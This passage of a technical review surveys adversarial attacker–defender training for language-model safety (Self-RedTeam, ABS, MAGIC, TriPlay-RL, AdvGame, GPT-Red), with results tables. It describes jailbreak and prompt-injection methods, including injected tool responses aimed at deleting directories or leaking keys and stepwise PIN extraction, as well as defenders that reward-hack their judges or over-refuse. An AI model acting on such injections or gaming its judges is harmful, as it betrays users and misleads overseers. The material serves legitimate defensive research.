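Part of this would also happen with two separate models, because any attacker that learns by reinforcement becomes less likely to repeat attacks that failed. Showing that sharing parameters is harmful requires identifying an effect that separate models would not have.

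When the attacker and defender share one set of parameters, the attacker's expected reward is always the negative of the defender's. Their full gradients are therefore opposites and sum to zero. If Self-RedTeam used the full gradients, the model would learn nothing from the zero-sum part of the reward.

It learns because each role's gradient passes only through the text that the role wrote. Call these partial gradients

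g_D = E[r·∇log π(y_D | y_A)] and g_A = −E[r·∇log π(y_A)]

The full gradient of the defender's reward is g_D − g_A, because the defender would also benefit if the model wrote weaker attacks. The attacker's is the negative of this, g_A − g_D. Training instead adds g_D and g_A, which gives the combined gradient above and is generally not zero. Each role also has its own instructions, so a large network can learn to behave differently in each.

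La Malfa and colleagues then ask how a small defender update affects the attacker. With full gradients, the attacker always loses exactly what the defender gains, which is true of any zero-sum game. With the partial gradients, a defender step of size η changes the attacker's expected reward by approximately

−η‖g_D‖² + η⟨g_A, g_D⟩

The term −η‖g_D‖² is the attacker's loss from facing a better defender, and it would be the same with separate models. The term η⟨g_A, g_D⟩ exists only because the roles share parameters. It is negative if the two updates point in opposing directions, in which case improving the defender also makes the model worse at writing attacks. This part of the first-order argument holds, but the algebra doesn't determine the sign or size of the effect of sharing.

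*Reflections and Fragments* directly measures the cosine between the two roles' gradients in each conversation, using a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters. The cosine is −1 for exactly opposite updates and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 250 malicious seeds, the mean was −0.010, about three times the size expected by chance, and the cosine was negative in 66% of the conversations. On average, adding the two updates cancelled 0.9% of their squared length.

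Two controls suggest that the conflict comes from the game. When the researchers paired the attacker's gradient from one conversation with the defender's from another, the mean cosine between them was +0.001. When they removed the rewards and made each role's own text more probable, it was +0.059. With separate adapters, the cosine was indistinguishable from zero.

The size of the conflict depends on how the trainer assigns rewards. The main measurement used scores for each turn of the conversation. When the reward came only from a final verdict, which is closer to Self-RedTeam's single exchange, the mean was −0.057. That is still far from −1, so "collision" seems too strong a word for most of what happens in a single update.

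However, the researchers took the shared-parameter measurements on the original model, before any shared training, so the measurements cannot show how small conflicts add up over many updates. The models' behaviour may also be better evidence of conflict than the cosine. For example, Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker often declined to attack, although its earlier safety training probably explains much of that.

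### One frozen model and two adapters

ABS removes the sharing term with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning would adjust 16.8 million numbers. Thin matrices of rank 16, meaning their shorter side is 16, contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many.

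The attacker and the defender each have their own adapter on the same frozen model, so updating one cannot change the other's parameters. They still influence each other through the prompts and responses they exchange, as adversarial training requires. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that a small enough step along the defender's gradient improves the defender against the current attacker. The proof does not guarantee that training converges or that the final defender is safe.

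La Malfa and colleagues adapted Self-RedTeam's code and kept its instructions, judge and mix of seeds. They compared ABS with fully fine-tuned Self-RedTeam models at three sizes of Qwen2.5. The last column shows the average score on five tests of reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Training | ASR on WildJailbreak | ASR on HarmBench | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
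| 3B | None | 94.9% | 24.1% | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 15.6% | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| 3B | ABS | 72.1% | 8.8% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| 7B | None | 89.7% | 23.4% | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 72.6% | 15.6% | 88.8% | 81.8% |
| 7B | ABS | 75.6% | 15.6% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| 14B | None | 84.5% | 11.9% | 98.4% | 87.4% |
| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 66.1% | 5.6% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| 14B | ABS | 70.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 87.4% |

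The advantage of ABS over Self-RedTeam disappears as the models get larger. On the paper's seven measures of resistance to harmful requests, ABS scores better on all seven at 3B. At 7B, each method scores better on three and they tie on one. At 14B, Self-RedTeam scores better on five.

The reasoning results follow a similar pattern. Self-RedTeam's 3B model fell from 69.9% to 50.3% on a common-sense test, while the ABS model stayed at 70.0%. At 14B, neither method lowered the average. The 14B ABS model scored the same as the untrained model on all five tests, so the adapter seems to have changed very little there.

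The table shows selected ABS runs. La Malfa and colleagues tried several adapter sizes and training lengths, and some runs collapsed into nonsense, typically a string of exclamation marks. One 7B adapter worked well after 50 steps, but after 100 steps its ASR on WildJailbreak was 100% and it answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests.

The adapters have between 0.9% and 3.3% as many parameters as the full model. The paper's claim of "up to 100x" greater parameter efficiency matches the smallest share, which is for a rank-16 adapter at 14B. The runs in the table trained roughly 30 to 90 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning would. Training fewer parameters saves memory, but the frozen model still has to generate all the text, and the largest run took five hours on three high-end GPUs.

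### Stronger attackers, but not always stronger defenders

La Malfa and colleagues also tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They ran each method's attacker first against the original Qwen model of the same size, then against the other method's defender (cross-play).

| Test | Size | ABS attacker's ASR | Self-RedTeam attacker's ASR | Difference in percentage points |
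|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the original model | 3B | 35% | 18% | 17 |
| Against the original model | 7B | 24% | 9% | 15 |
| Against the other method's defender | 3B | 17% | 6% | 11 |
| Against the other method's defender | 7B | 18% | 6% | 12 |

The paper summarises these results as attack success rates about 15% and 10% higher, but those figures are percentage-point differences. The ABS attackers succeeded about two to three times as often. With only 100 requests, an 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

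The tests against the original model are clearer evidence than cross-play that the ABS attackers are stronger, because both attackers face the same defender. In cross-play, the defenders also differ, so a gap in results could come from the attacker or the defender.

At 3B, part of the gap comes from basic competence. According to GPT-5.4's analysis, Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of the prompt itself. At 7B, Self-RedTeam's attacks were coherent but short and easy to recognise. ABS attacks averaged 251 tokens, compared with 90 for Self-RedTeam, and used slightly more varied wording, but the two methods' attacks were about equally varied in meaning.

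If weak attackers limited Self-RedTeam's defenders, the stronger ABS attackers should have produced better ones. The 3B results fit this explanation. At 7B, however, the ABS attacker succeeded more than twice as often as Self-RedTeam's against the original model, but the ABS defender was about as safe as Self-RedTeam's.

### MAGIC: teaching the attacker before the game

MAGIC trains two complete models, so the attacker can be fine-tuned without changing the defender. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary instruction-following model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so they first fine-tuned the attacker on examples from SorryBench, a dataset of 8,800 harmful prompts rewritten with 20 strategies such as role-play and persuasion. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the missing reasoning that leads from each original prompt to its rewritten version. They also added 20,000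 benign prompts with disguised versions.

The attacker and defender then took turns training with GRPO on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 benign seeds. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak fell from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. The classifier Qwen3Guard was the judge in both training and this test.

MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam was smaller when GPT-4o was the judge and the attacks adapted to the defender. PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam, down from 44.4% against the original model. In X-Teaming's conversations, MAGIC still failed on 85.4% of harmful goals, compared with 89.9% for Self-RedTeam.

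These results can safely be compared only with others from the same paper, not with those for ABS. Self-RedTeam's 7B model has an ASR on WildJailbreak of 44.2% in MAGIC's tests, 48.9% in the Self-RedTeam paper and 72.6% in the ABS paper.

MAGIC's main ablation, unlike Self-RedTeam's, includes a defender that trains against a capable but frozen attacker. The results are for the 7B model, and the first two result columns use WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

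| Training | ASR on harmful requests | Benign requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker that has learned to reason | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Ordinary model as attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

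Full MAGIC has the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the trained models. The benefit of a learning attacker is that the defender is more helpful. It answers more benign requests and follows ordinary instructions better than a defender trained against the frozen attacker.

On the disguised requests, this may be only a different balance between safety and helpfulness. The share of harmful requests that succeed plus the share of benign ones that go unanswered is 23.0 percentage points for full MAGIC and 21.1 for the version with a frozen attacker. The advantage on XSTest and AlpacaEval is clearer, but it doesn't hold at every model size. The 14B version of MAGIC answered 88.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 93.6% before training, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

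### TriPlay-RL: training the judge as well

TriPlay-RL trains an evaluator as well as an attacker and a defender. Tan and colleagues start all three from the same Qwen3 model and train them one at a time. The evaluator sorts responses into unsafe ones, bare refusals and safe, useful guidance. Its training labels come from majority votes among several other models. The attacker gets reward for beating several target models and loses reward for repeating attacks that already worked.

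After ten rounds, the 14B defender's ASR on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, with little change in its reasoning scores. The 14B evaluator's accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. The smaller evaluators reached only 56.2% at 4B and 64.3% at 8B, which makes them doubtful sources of reward.

The main ablation measures how varied the attacks are, with higher scores meaning more variety. The full system scored 0.588, and removing the penalty for repetition lowered the score to 0.514. When only the attacker learned, the score was 0.156 with the penalty and 0.004 without it. The attacker trained alone without the penalty beat one weak model 98.2% of the time but a standard Llama 3.1 model only 0.2% of the time, compared with 85.4% and 6.6% for the full system.

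This supports Liu and colleagues' finding that a learning defender helps keep attacks varied. It doesn't show that training the evaluator helps, because the attacker-only runs froze the defender and the evaluator together. Tan and colleagues leave open whether one model could play all three roles.

### Whether separate parameters make the difference

ABS comes closest to isolating the effect of giving each role its own parameters, but unlike Self-RedTeam, it also trains small adapters instead of the whole model. Small adapters can limit damage to a model's other abilities whether or not the roles share them. This might explain why ABS preserved the 3B model's reasoning, and perhaps why the 3B attacker wrote usable prompts more often. MAGIC differs from Self-RedTeam in even more ways, including the judge, the training algorithm and the attacker's preparation.

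Separate parameters don't ensure varied attacks either. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker had its own LoRA adapter and still settled into a few ways of framing requests. They kept the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked overfitting the defender to those few strategies.

Separating the roles has practical benefits even if gradient conflict is minor. A developer can teach the attacker to attack without making the defender more likely to do so, or train one attacker against several defenders, as Wallace and colleagues do for GPT-Red. The evidence that separation itself helps is strongest in small models and weak at 14B. None of these papers reports a direct test, which would compare one adapter trained for both roles with two adapters of the same total size, using the same seeds, judge and number of updates.

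## AdvGame: preference comparisons inside an attacker–defender game

AdvGame also trains separate attacker and defender models, but both learn from pairwise comparisons, using losses like DPO's. The attacker generates the prompts as it learns. A language model makes all the comparisons, so the method uses no human preferences. Anselm Paulus and colleagues at Meta released AdvGame in December 2025, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, and published it at ICML in 2026.

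### Two objectives that depend on each other

Each game starts with a seed prompt s and its class c, which is harmful or benign. The attacker ρ sees both and writes an attack x. The defender π sees only the attack and writes a response y. The two models maximise

Attacker: E[R_att(c, s, x, y)] − β·KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ref)

Defender: E[R_def(c, s, x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each line has the same form as the RLHF objective, but the defender's prompts come from the current attacker instead of a dataset. The attacker's reward depends on the current defender's responses, so a change in either model changes the other's objective.

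The KL penalty on the defender keeps its text readable for users. Paulus and colleagues also penalise the attacker, although its text does not need to be readable, because there are far too many possible strings to search and far fewer readable ones. A defender would probably become more robust if the attacker tried every possible string. Because the attacker is restricted to readable text, Paulus and colleagues do not aim to protect the defender against methods such as GCG, which uses a model's gradients to find nonsensical strings that break its safety training.

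AdvGame keeps the attacker and defender as separate models, based on the view that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender.

### The gibberish problem

On a benign seed, the defender's judge prefers the more helpful and direct response. On a harmful seed, it prefers the response that better deflects the request by offering safe information on a related subject. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker poses as a medical researcher who needs patients' records. The defender says it cannot provide them and explains how to apply to the health authority and an ethics board. The judge is instructed to score deflection from 0 to 10, giving 8 to 10 for an excellent deflection, 3 to 5 for a bare refusal, and 0 to 2 for a direct answer or unreadable text.

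Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward would make the attacker's task too easy. Gibberish is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer, so the attacker could win on every seed by confusing the defender into writing nonsense, without learning how to extract harmful help.

AdvGame therefore gives the attacker a goal of its own. The attacker does better when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a benign one. The invented scores below show the difference for a harmful seed that asks for a confidential PIN and a benign seed that asks for an email summary.

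| Seed | Defender's response | Defender's score | Attacker's score if zero-sum | Attacker's score in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN | Gives the PIN | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| PIN | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PIN | Explains how owners reset a PIN | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Summary | Summarises the email | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Summary | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summary | Gives general advice about email | 0 | 0 | 9 |

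Under the zero-sum reward, the attacker scores as much for a gibberish response as for one that reveals the PIN. In AdvGame, the attacker scores no more for gibberish than for a failed attack. The two sides' scores add up to 9 for every sensible response and to 0 for gibberish, so both sides lose when the response is gibberish.

Paulus and colleagues report no zero-sum run of their own system, so only their argument supports this change. The argument also depends on what the judge measures. Eliciting gibberish benefits the attacker when its reward is the negative of a score for good deflection, but much less when its reward is a score for harm. Self-RedTeam's game is zero-sum, but its classifier would probably label a gibberish reply to a harmful prompt as harmless and not a refusal, which earns the attacker less than a harmful answer. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another zero-sum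 system, in which a judge rates how badly each response violates the usage rules. Gibberish violates few rules, so it should earn that attacker little. The paper argues that the zero-sum reward stabilises training and prevents solutions in which both sides' rewards rise together.

### One training step

Training repeats the following steps.

1. The trainer draws a batch of harmful and benign seeds.
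2. The attacker writes two attacks for each seed.
3. A faithfulness judge checks whether each attack keeps the seed's intent.
4. The defender writes two responses to each faithful attack.
5. The defender's judge compares the two responses to each attack. The winner and loser become a training pair for the defender.
6. The attacker's judge compares the two attacks by the responses they drew. The winner and loser become a training pair for the attacker.
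7. The trainer updates both models on their pairs with the DPO loss.

A seed with two faithful attacks therefore produces four responses, two training pairs for the defender and one for the attacker.

The faithfulness check stops the attacker from replacing a difficult request with an easy one. If only one attack is faithful, it wins automatically, and if neither is, the trainer skips the seed. The check is stricter than Self-RedTeam's, which only compares the harmful or benign labels of the seed and the attack. The judges that compare responses see the seed but not the attack, so the attacker's text cannot mislead them directly.

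For the attacker's comparison, the judge considers only the response to each attack that the defender's judge ranked higher. Suppose an attack posing as an administrator draws one leak of the PIN and one good deflection, while an attack using a story draws one leak and one response that hints at the first digit. The judge compares the deflection with the hint and picks the story attack, because the hint complies more.

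This favours attacks that work reliably. If an attack obtains the PIN with probability q on each try, the probability that both responses leak it is q², so an attack that works half the time gets credit for a leak only a quarter of the time. Paulus and colleagues call this optimistic training, because the attacker faces a slightly better defender than the current one. They found that it produced a slightly better defender.

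The models that write the attacks and responses are moving averages of the models being trained. After each step, each average moves part of the way towards the newest parameters. The idea comes from Nash-MD, a preference method in which a model plays against a blend of its current and initial versions. Sampling from that exact blend would require a sum over every possible response, so AdvGame uses the moving average instead. When training ends, the averages become the finished attacker and defender.

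How far they lag behind is unclear. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which usually means the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step and lags by about 20 steps. Their printed formula instead gives the 95% weight to the new parameters, which would leave almost no lag. Averaging made a large difference in their experiments, so the usual meaning seems more likely.

### A unique equilibrium, and what it assumes

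A second version of AdvGame replaces DPO with identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO uses the probability of winning a comparison directly, without assuming an underlying Bradley–Terry score. This lets it represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also limits the reward that any response can receive. The argument for a unique equilibrium is most straightforward for this version.

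For a fixed seed and attack, the defender's problem is a game between two response policies. Each policy maximizes its chance of winning the judge's comparison, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. If each policy has a separate, freely adjustable probability for every possible response, the chance of winning is linear in each policy's probabilities, and the KL penalties add enough curvature to leave exactly one equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues then substitute this equilibrium defender into the attacker's problem, which has the same form, and get a unique attacker by the same reasoning.

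A language model is not such a table, because changing its response to one prompt also changes its responses to others. The ideal defender also receives the seed and whether it is harmful, while the trained defender receives only the attack. If the same message could come from a harmful seed or a benign one, only the ideal defender can respond differently in each case. Finally, the algorithm's updates depend on the equilibrium opponents, which it estimates using the current averages. The argument therefore shows that the idealised game has one equilibrium, but not that training reaches it.

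The equilibrium is not necessarily safe either, because the KL penalty that makes it unique also keeps the defender close to a reference model that an attacker can beat. Suppose every response to an attack is either safe or unsafe and the judge always prefers a safe one, with ties counting as half a win. Against the equilibrium defender, a safe response's probability of winning is then exactly 1/2 higher than an unsafe one's. The KL-penalised solution multiplies the reference model's odds of a safe response by e^(0.5/β). Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1, which gives a factor of about 148. An attack that beats the reference model half the time would still succeed 0.7% of the time at equilibrium, and one that beats it 99% of the time would succeed 40% of the time.

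### Safety, usefulness and over-refusal

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful and benign prompts from WildJailbreak. Each run had up to 48 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. A larger Qwen model judged the Qwen training runs. GPT-4o judged the safety tests, so the gains are less likely to come from exploiting the training judge.

The table compares the DPO version with the original models and Self-RedTeam. The HarmBench column covers requests combined with ready-made jailbreaks, and Arena-Hard measures how well a model handles difficult user requests.

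| Model | Training | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Disguised benign requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 55.5 |
| Qwen | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 52.2 |
| Qwen | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 61.3 |
| Llama | None | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 33.6 |
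| Llama | Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 13.6 |
| Llama | AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam on all three tests, and it improved on DAN, where Self-RedTeam made no difference. The defender refused a few more disguised benign requests. Its general knowledge did not change and its Arena-Hard score rose, but its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.1 to 64.5.

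Bullwinkel and colleagues reprint the Self-RedTeam results in a table beside a different measurement of the original Qwen model, which makes Self-RedTeam look worse on XSTest and HarmBench than it was. In the figures above, which come from the same tests before and after training, XSTest compliance hardly changed and the HarmBench ASR fell by almost half.

The Llama results are more mixed. AdvGame's defender answers only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's benign requests, which are written like jailbreaks, down from 98.8%. Yet it answers more of XSTest's harmless requests than before, even though they contain alarming words. The Llama defender seems to have learned to refuse prompts structured like jailbreaks, even when the request is harmless. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker, which found too few of the benign attacks that would have taught the defender to answer such prompts.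 Self-RedTeam shows a similar drop on Llama, which fits this explanation but would also fit some other peculiarity of the model. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding varied benign prompts written like jailbreaks, which they left out to study the game by itself.

DAN prompts are the other weak point. AdvGame's Llama defender still fails on 42.0% of them, while three other defences, tested on the closely related Llama 3, fail on 1% or fewer. Those defences reduce usefulness more. The safest of them answers only 11.2% of the disguised benign requests, and none scores above 22.1 on Arena-Hard.

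### Attacks that adapt to the defender

The next table gives the share of HarmBench requests for which each attack method succeeded at least once. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to revise its attacks, but it explores several lines of attack at once. The last column gives results for AdvGame's own attacker with ten attempts per request.

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
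|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama | None | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame has a large advantage over Self-RedTeam on the readable attacks but none on GCG. One would expect this, since the KL penalty confined AdvGame's attacker to readable text.

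The experiments do not test the finished defender against a new attacker trained by reinforcement learning. In Go, such attackers broke defences that had looked sound. AdvGame's own attacker is a weaker substitute, because the defender learned to resist it throughout training.

Paulus and colleagues describe this attacker as a general-purpose tool for testing arbitrary models. It writes its ten attacks without any feedback, yet it beats PAIR and TAP on the original Qwen. Paulus and colleagues tested it only on versions of the model it started from, so it is unknown whether it transfers to other models. Trained attackers can transfer to new models. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1, and in conversations of up to five turns it succeeded on 82% to 93% of harmful requests against Phi, Llama and Gemma models that were not used in its training.

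### Which parts of the method matter

Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the Qwen system at a time, except in the GRPO row. That version also replaces comparisons with scores and does not use the moving averages.

| Version | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Full method with IPO | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 64.4 |
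| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No moving averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

Training the attacker made the smallest difference of the three single changes to the DPO version. Training the defender against an attacker that never improved still cut the ASR on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 16.6%, about 87% of the full method's improvement. Unlike a fixed dataset, this attacker kept writing new attacks throughout training. Using an attacker that did improve halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak but changed little on HarmBench. No range over repeated runs is reported, so the smaller differences could partly be chance.

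The moving averages mattered most. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without them, a model overfits to its most recent changes. With GRPO, however, averaging raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%, and on DAN from 31.7% to 63.7%, far above the untrained model's 36.3%. GRPO seems to need text from the latest version of the model. Averaging therefore suits DPO and IPO but is a poor default for other methods.

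Paulus and colleagues also found that GRPO's rewards fluctuated heavily, and they conclude that preference losses give safer defenders. This holds for Qwen, but on Llama the GRPO defender had the lowest attack success rates of all, 1.5% on WildJailbreak and 0.3% on DAN. However, it had become far too cautious, answering only 45.6% of the disguised benign requests, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7.

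The rest of the training recipe also accounts for much of GRPO's disadvantage on Qwen. When the judge scores responses separately, the DPO version does worse than GRPO on WildJailbreak (30.8% vs. 22.3%), about the same on HarmBench, and better on DAN. Without moving averages, DPO does much worse than GRPO on WildJailbreak.

### Do comparisons resist reward hacking?

A judge that scores one response at a time has to apply the same standard across very different requests. Paulus and colleagues argue that such scores are inconsistent and hard to check, which makes them easy to exploit, and that a judge comparing responses only has to put them in the right order. Their main evidence is a run that used the same learning algorithm, but in which the judge scored each response separately and the higher score won. The defender was less safe and less useful than the one trained with side-by-side judging.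 This is good evidence that side-by-side judging worked better in this system.

It is weaker evidence about the reason. Rewards looked higher during the run with separate scores, and Paulus and colleagues take the high rewards and poor test results together as evidence of reward hacking. But they also point out that each run's curve came from its own judge, and one judge may give higher scores than the other. A clearer test would use one independent judge to score both runs throughout, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model.

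Separate scores may also carry less information than comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave language-model judges pairs of responses that were equally good by design. Judges that scored the responses separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. If AdvGame's judge often gives two responses the same score, the defender would learn nothing from many of the pairs, even without exploiting anything.

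The two kinds of judge are also fairly similar despite their names. In Paulus and colleagues' sample instructions, the "pairwise" judge reads both responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Their experiment therefore tests whether the judge should see the other response while scoring. In the GRPO version, showing the judge both responses improved safety but noticeably reduced usefulness.

Research on judges outside co-training gives reasons for doubt. Tripathi and colleagues took the response that a judge had rejected and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Judges then switched to the altered response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses directly, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately. The judges included Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 72 billion parameters, from the same family as AdvGame's. A defender that discovered such a style could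 hack the reward by winning comparisons without becoming safer. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) similarly reports that comparisons were more accurate on ordinary examples, while separate scores were more accurate on examples designed to mislead the judge.

Comparisons can be unstable too. A judge may change its verdict when the two responses swap places. Judging one response at a time avoids this problem, and *J1* (2025) tries to reduce it through training. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two GPT models gave pairs of responses average scores that differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. The models still picked winners when forced to choose, but often picked differently when asked again. Random reversals like these do less harm in training than a consistent bias, such as a preference for assertive answers, because they partly cancel out over many pairs.

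AdvGame's comparisons may be easier than the ones in these studies. A response that leaks a PIN differs in substance from one that deflects the request, so style is less likely to decide the comparison. As the defender improves, though, more pairs will contain two safe responses, and style could matter more.

Paulus and colleagues cite *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that language models are better at comparing than at scoring. Its main result is that DPO and GRPO perform about equally well when a single model trains on fresh responses. Any large advantage for DPO would therefore have to come from the attacker–defender game or from the particular set-up.

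Bullwinkel and colleagues provide the best evidence that the set-up is responsible. They trained an attacker and a defender with GRPO on scores that GPT-4.1 gave using detailed rubrics, and normalised each kind of reward separately. Every variant they tried trained stably in all three runs. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, their Qwen defender matched AdvGame's 4.7% failure rate on HarmBench but failed more often on WildJailbreak (21.2% against 8.5%) and DAN (24.0% against 10.3%).

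That comparison is rough. AdvGame's seeds came from WildJailbreak and theirs came from another collection of harmful requests, which probably favours AdvGame on WildJailbreak's test. On over-refusal, their defender answers 93.6% of XSTest's harmless requests and AdvGame's answers 81.2%, but each score is within about two points of what the same team measured for the original model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero if it answered an English request with more than 30% non-Latin letters, so that it could not exploit the judge's scores by switching languages. Comparing responses side by side might not remove that loophole, since a judge that misreads a language can also misread it in a comparison.

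## GPT-Red: co-training at the scale of a frontier model

AdvGame and its predecessors trained fairly small models, mostly on single exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful. OpenAI announced a much larger attacker, GPT-Red, on July 15, 2026. Its main targets are agents that read email, browse the web and run code. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, using roughly as much computing power as the company used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. They describe this as the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that the public cannot use it for attacks.

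### What the attacker may change

Under its threat model, which defines what an attacker can see and do, GPT-Red may edit one tool response, or a small set of unprivileged files, that the defender reads during its task. For example, it can replace one search result when the defender is searching the web, or alter a downloaded market report when the defender is making slides. It may not edit files that carry the user's authority, such as AGENTS.md, in which users tell a coding agent how to work.

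The attacker usually receives the user's latest message and the original content at the place where its text will go. It has no access to the defender's parameters, but it can send the defender a limited number of trial attacks. Sometimes it receives a record of everything the defender did in response, often with the probabilities of the defender's output tokens. Someone who plants text on a web page would rarely get this much feedback, although they could test attacks on a public model first.

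Programs and language models check every submitted attack against these limits, and an invalid attack receives no reward. Some checks require the text to match the format of a real tool response or to stay below a certain length. Without such checks, the attacker could learn to win by rewriting parts of the defender's environment that no outsider controls.

### A tool for testing drafts

GPT-Red works in a terminal. It saves a draft attack to a file and passes the file to a tool, which puts the text in the agreed place, runs the defender from there and returns the result with feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and try again, or write code that produces and tests many variants at once. In one example, it found the PIN 3207 by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and working out which group contained the PIN. With ten groups per round, this method can identify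 a four-digit PIN in four rounds.

To measure how much this feedback helps, Wallace and colleagues had the same frozen attacker either write independent attacks or use the tool to revise its attack after each response, with the same number of queries each way. The tasks came from IH-Challenge, the dataset by Guo and colleagues in which a low-priority message has to make the defender break a high-priority instruction. A task counted as broken if at least one attempt worked. The attacker broke more tasks when it revised its attacks, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. It didn't learn between tasks in either condition, so the difference came from the feedback.

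### The training loop

Each iteration of GPT-Red's training has seven steps.

1. The trainer samples a task, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a chosen defender.
2. The trainer selects a place for the attack, usually a tool response, and a goal, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside address. It tells the attacker what the threat model allows it to know.
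3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one. The trainer discards the test runs.
4. The trainer checks that the attack and the task are valid, and gives a reward of zero if the attack is not.
5. The trainer inserts the attack, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
6. Checks specific to the task determine whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished its work.
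7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

Because the test runs are discarded, the defender trains only on the attack the attacker finally chose, not on the many failed drafts.

### How ordinary tasks become attack environments

Most of the environments started as ordinary training tasks for OpenAI's models. For example, a task in which an agent answers a question from the user's email already has a request, the necessary tools and a way to check the answer. The trainer pauses the agent when it opens an email, lets the attacker rewrite the body, and then resumes the agent. OpenAI can therefore add attack environments as it adds new kinds of tasks, and the defender trains against attacks in the situations it will face with users.

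The text environments cover web search, email and calendars, functions supplied by outside developers, and programming. In other environments, the attack is an image, such as an advertisement on a web page or a scanned document. If the attacker replaces an image that the defender needs, the replacement must keep the facts needed to answer the user's question. Otherwise the attacker could make the defender fail by removing those facts.

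The task's original check also provides the second part of the defender's reward. An agent that ignored everything its tools returned would withstand every indirect injection, but it could not summarise an email. To earn its reward, the defender has to use the email's contents while ignoring any unauthorised instructions in it. Self-RedTeam tests resistance and usefulness on separate harmful and benign prompts, whereas here a single attacked task tests both.

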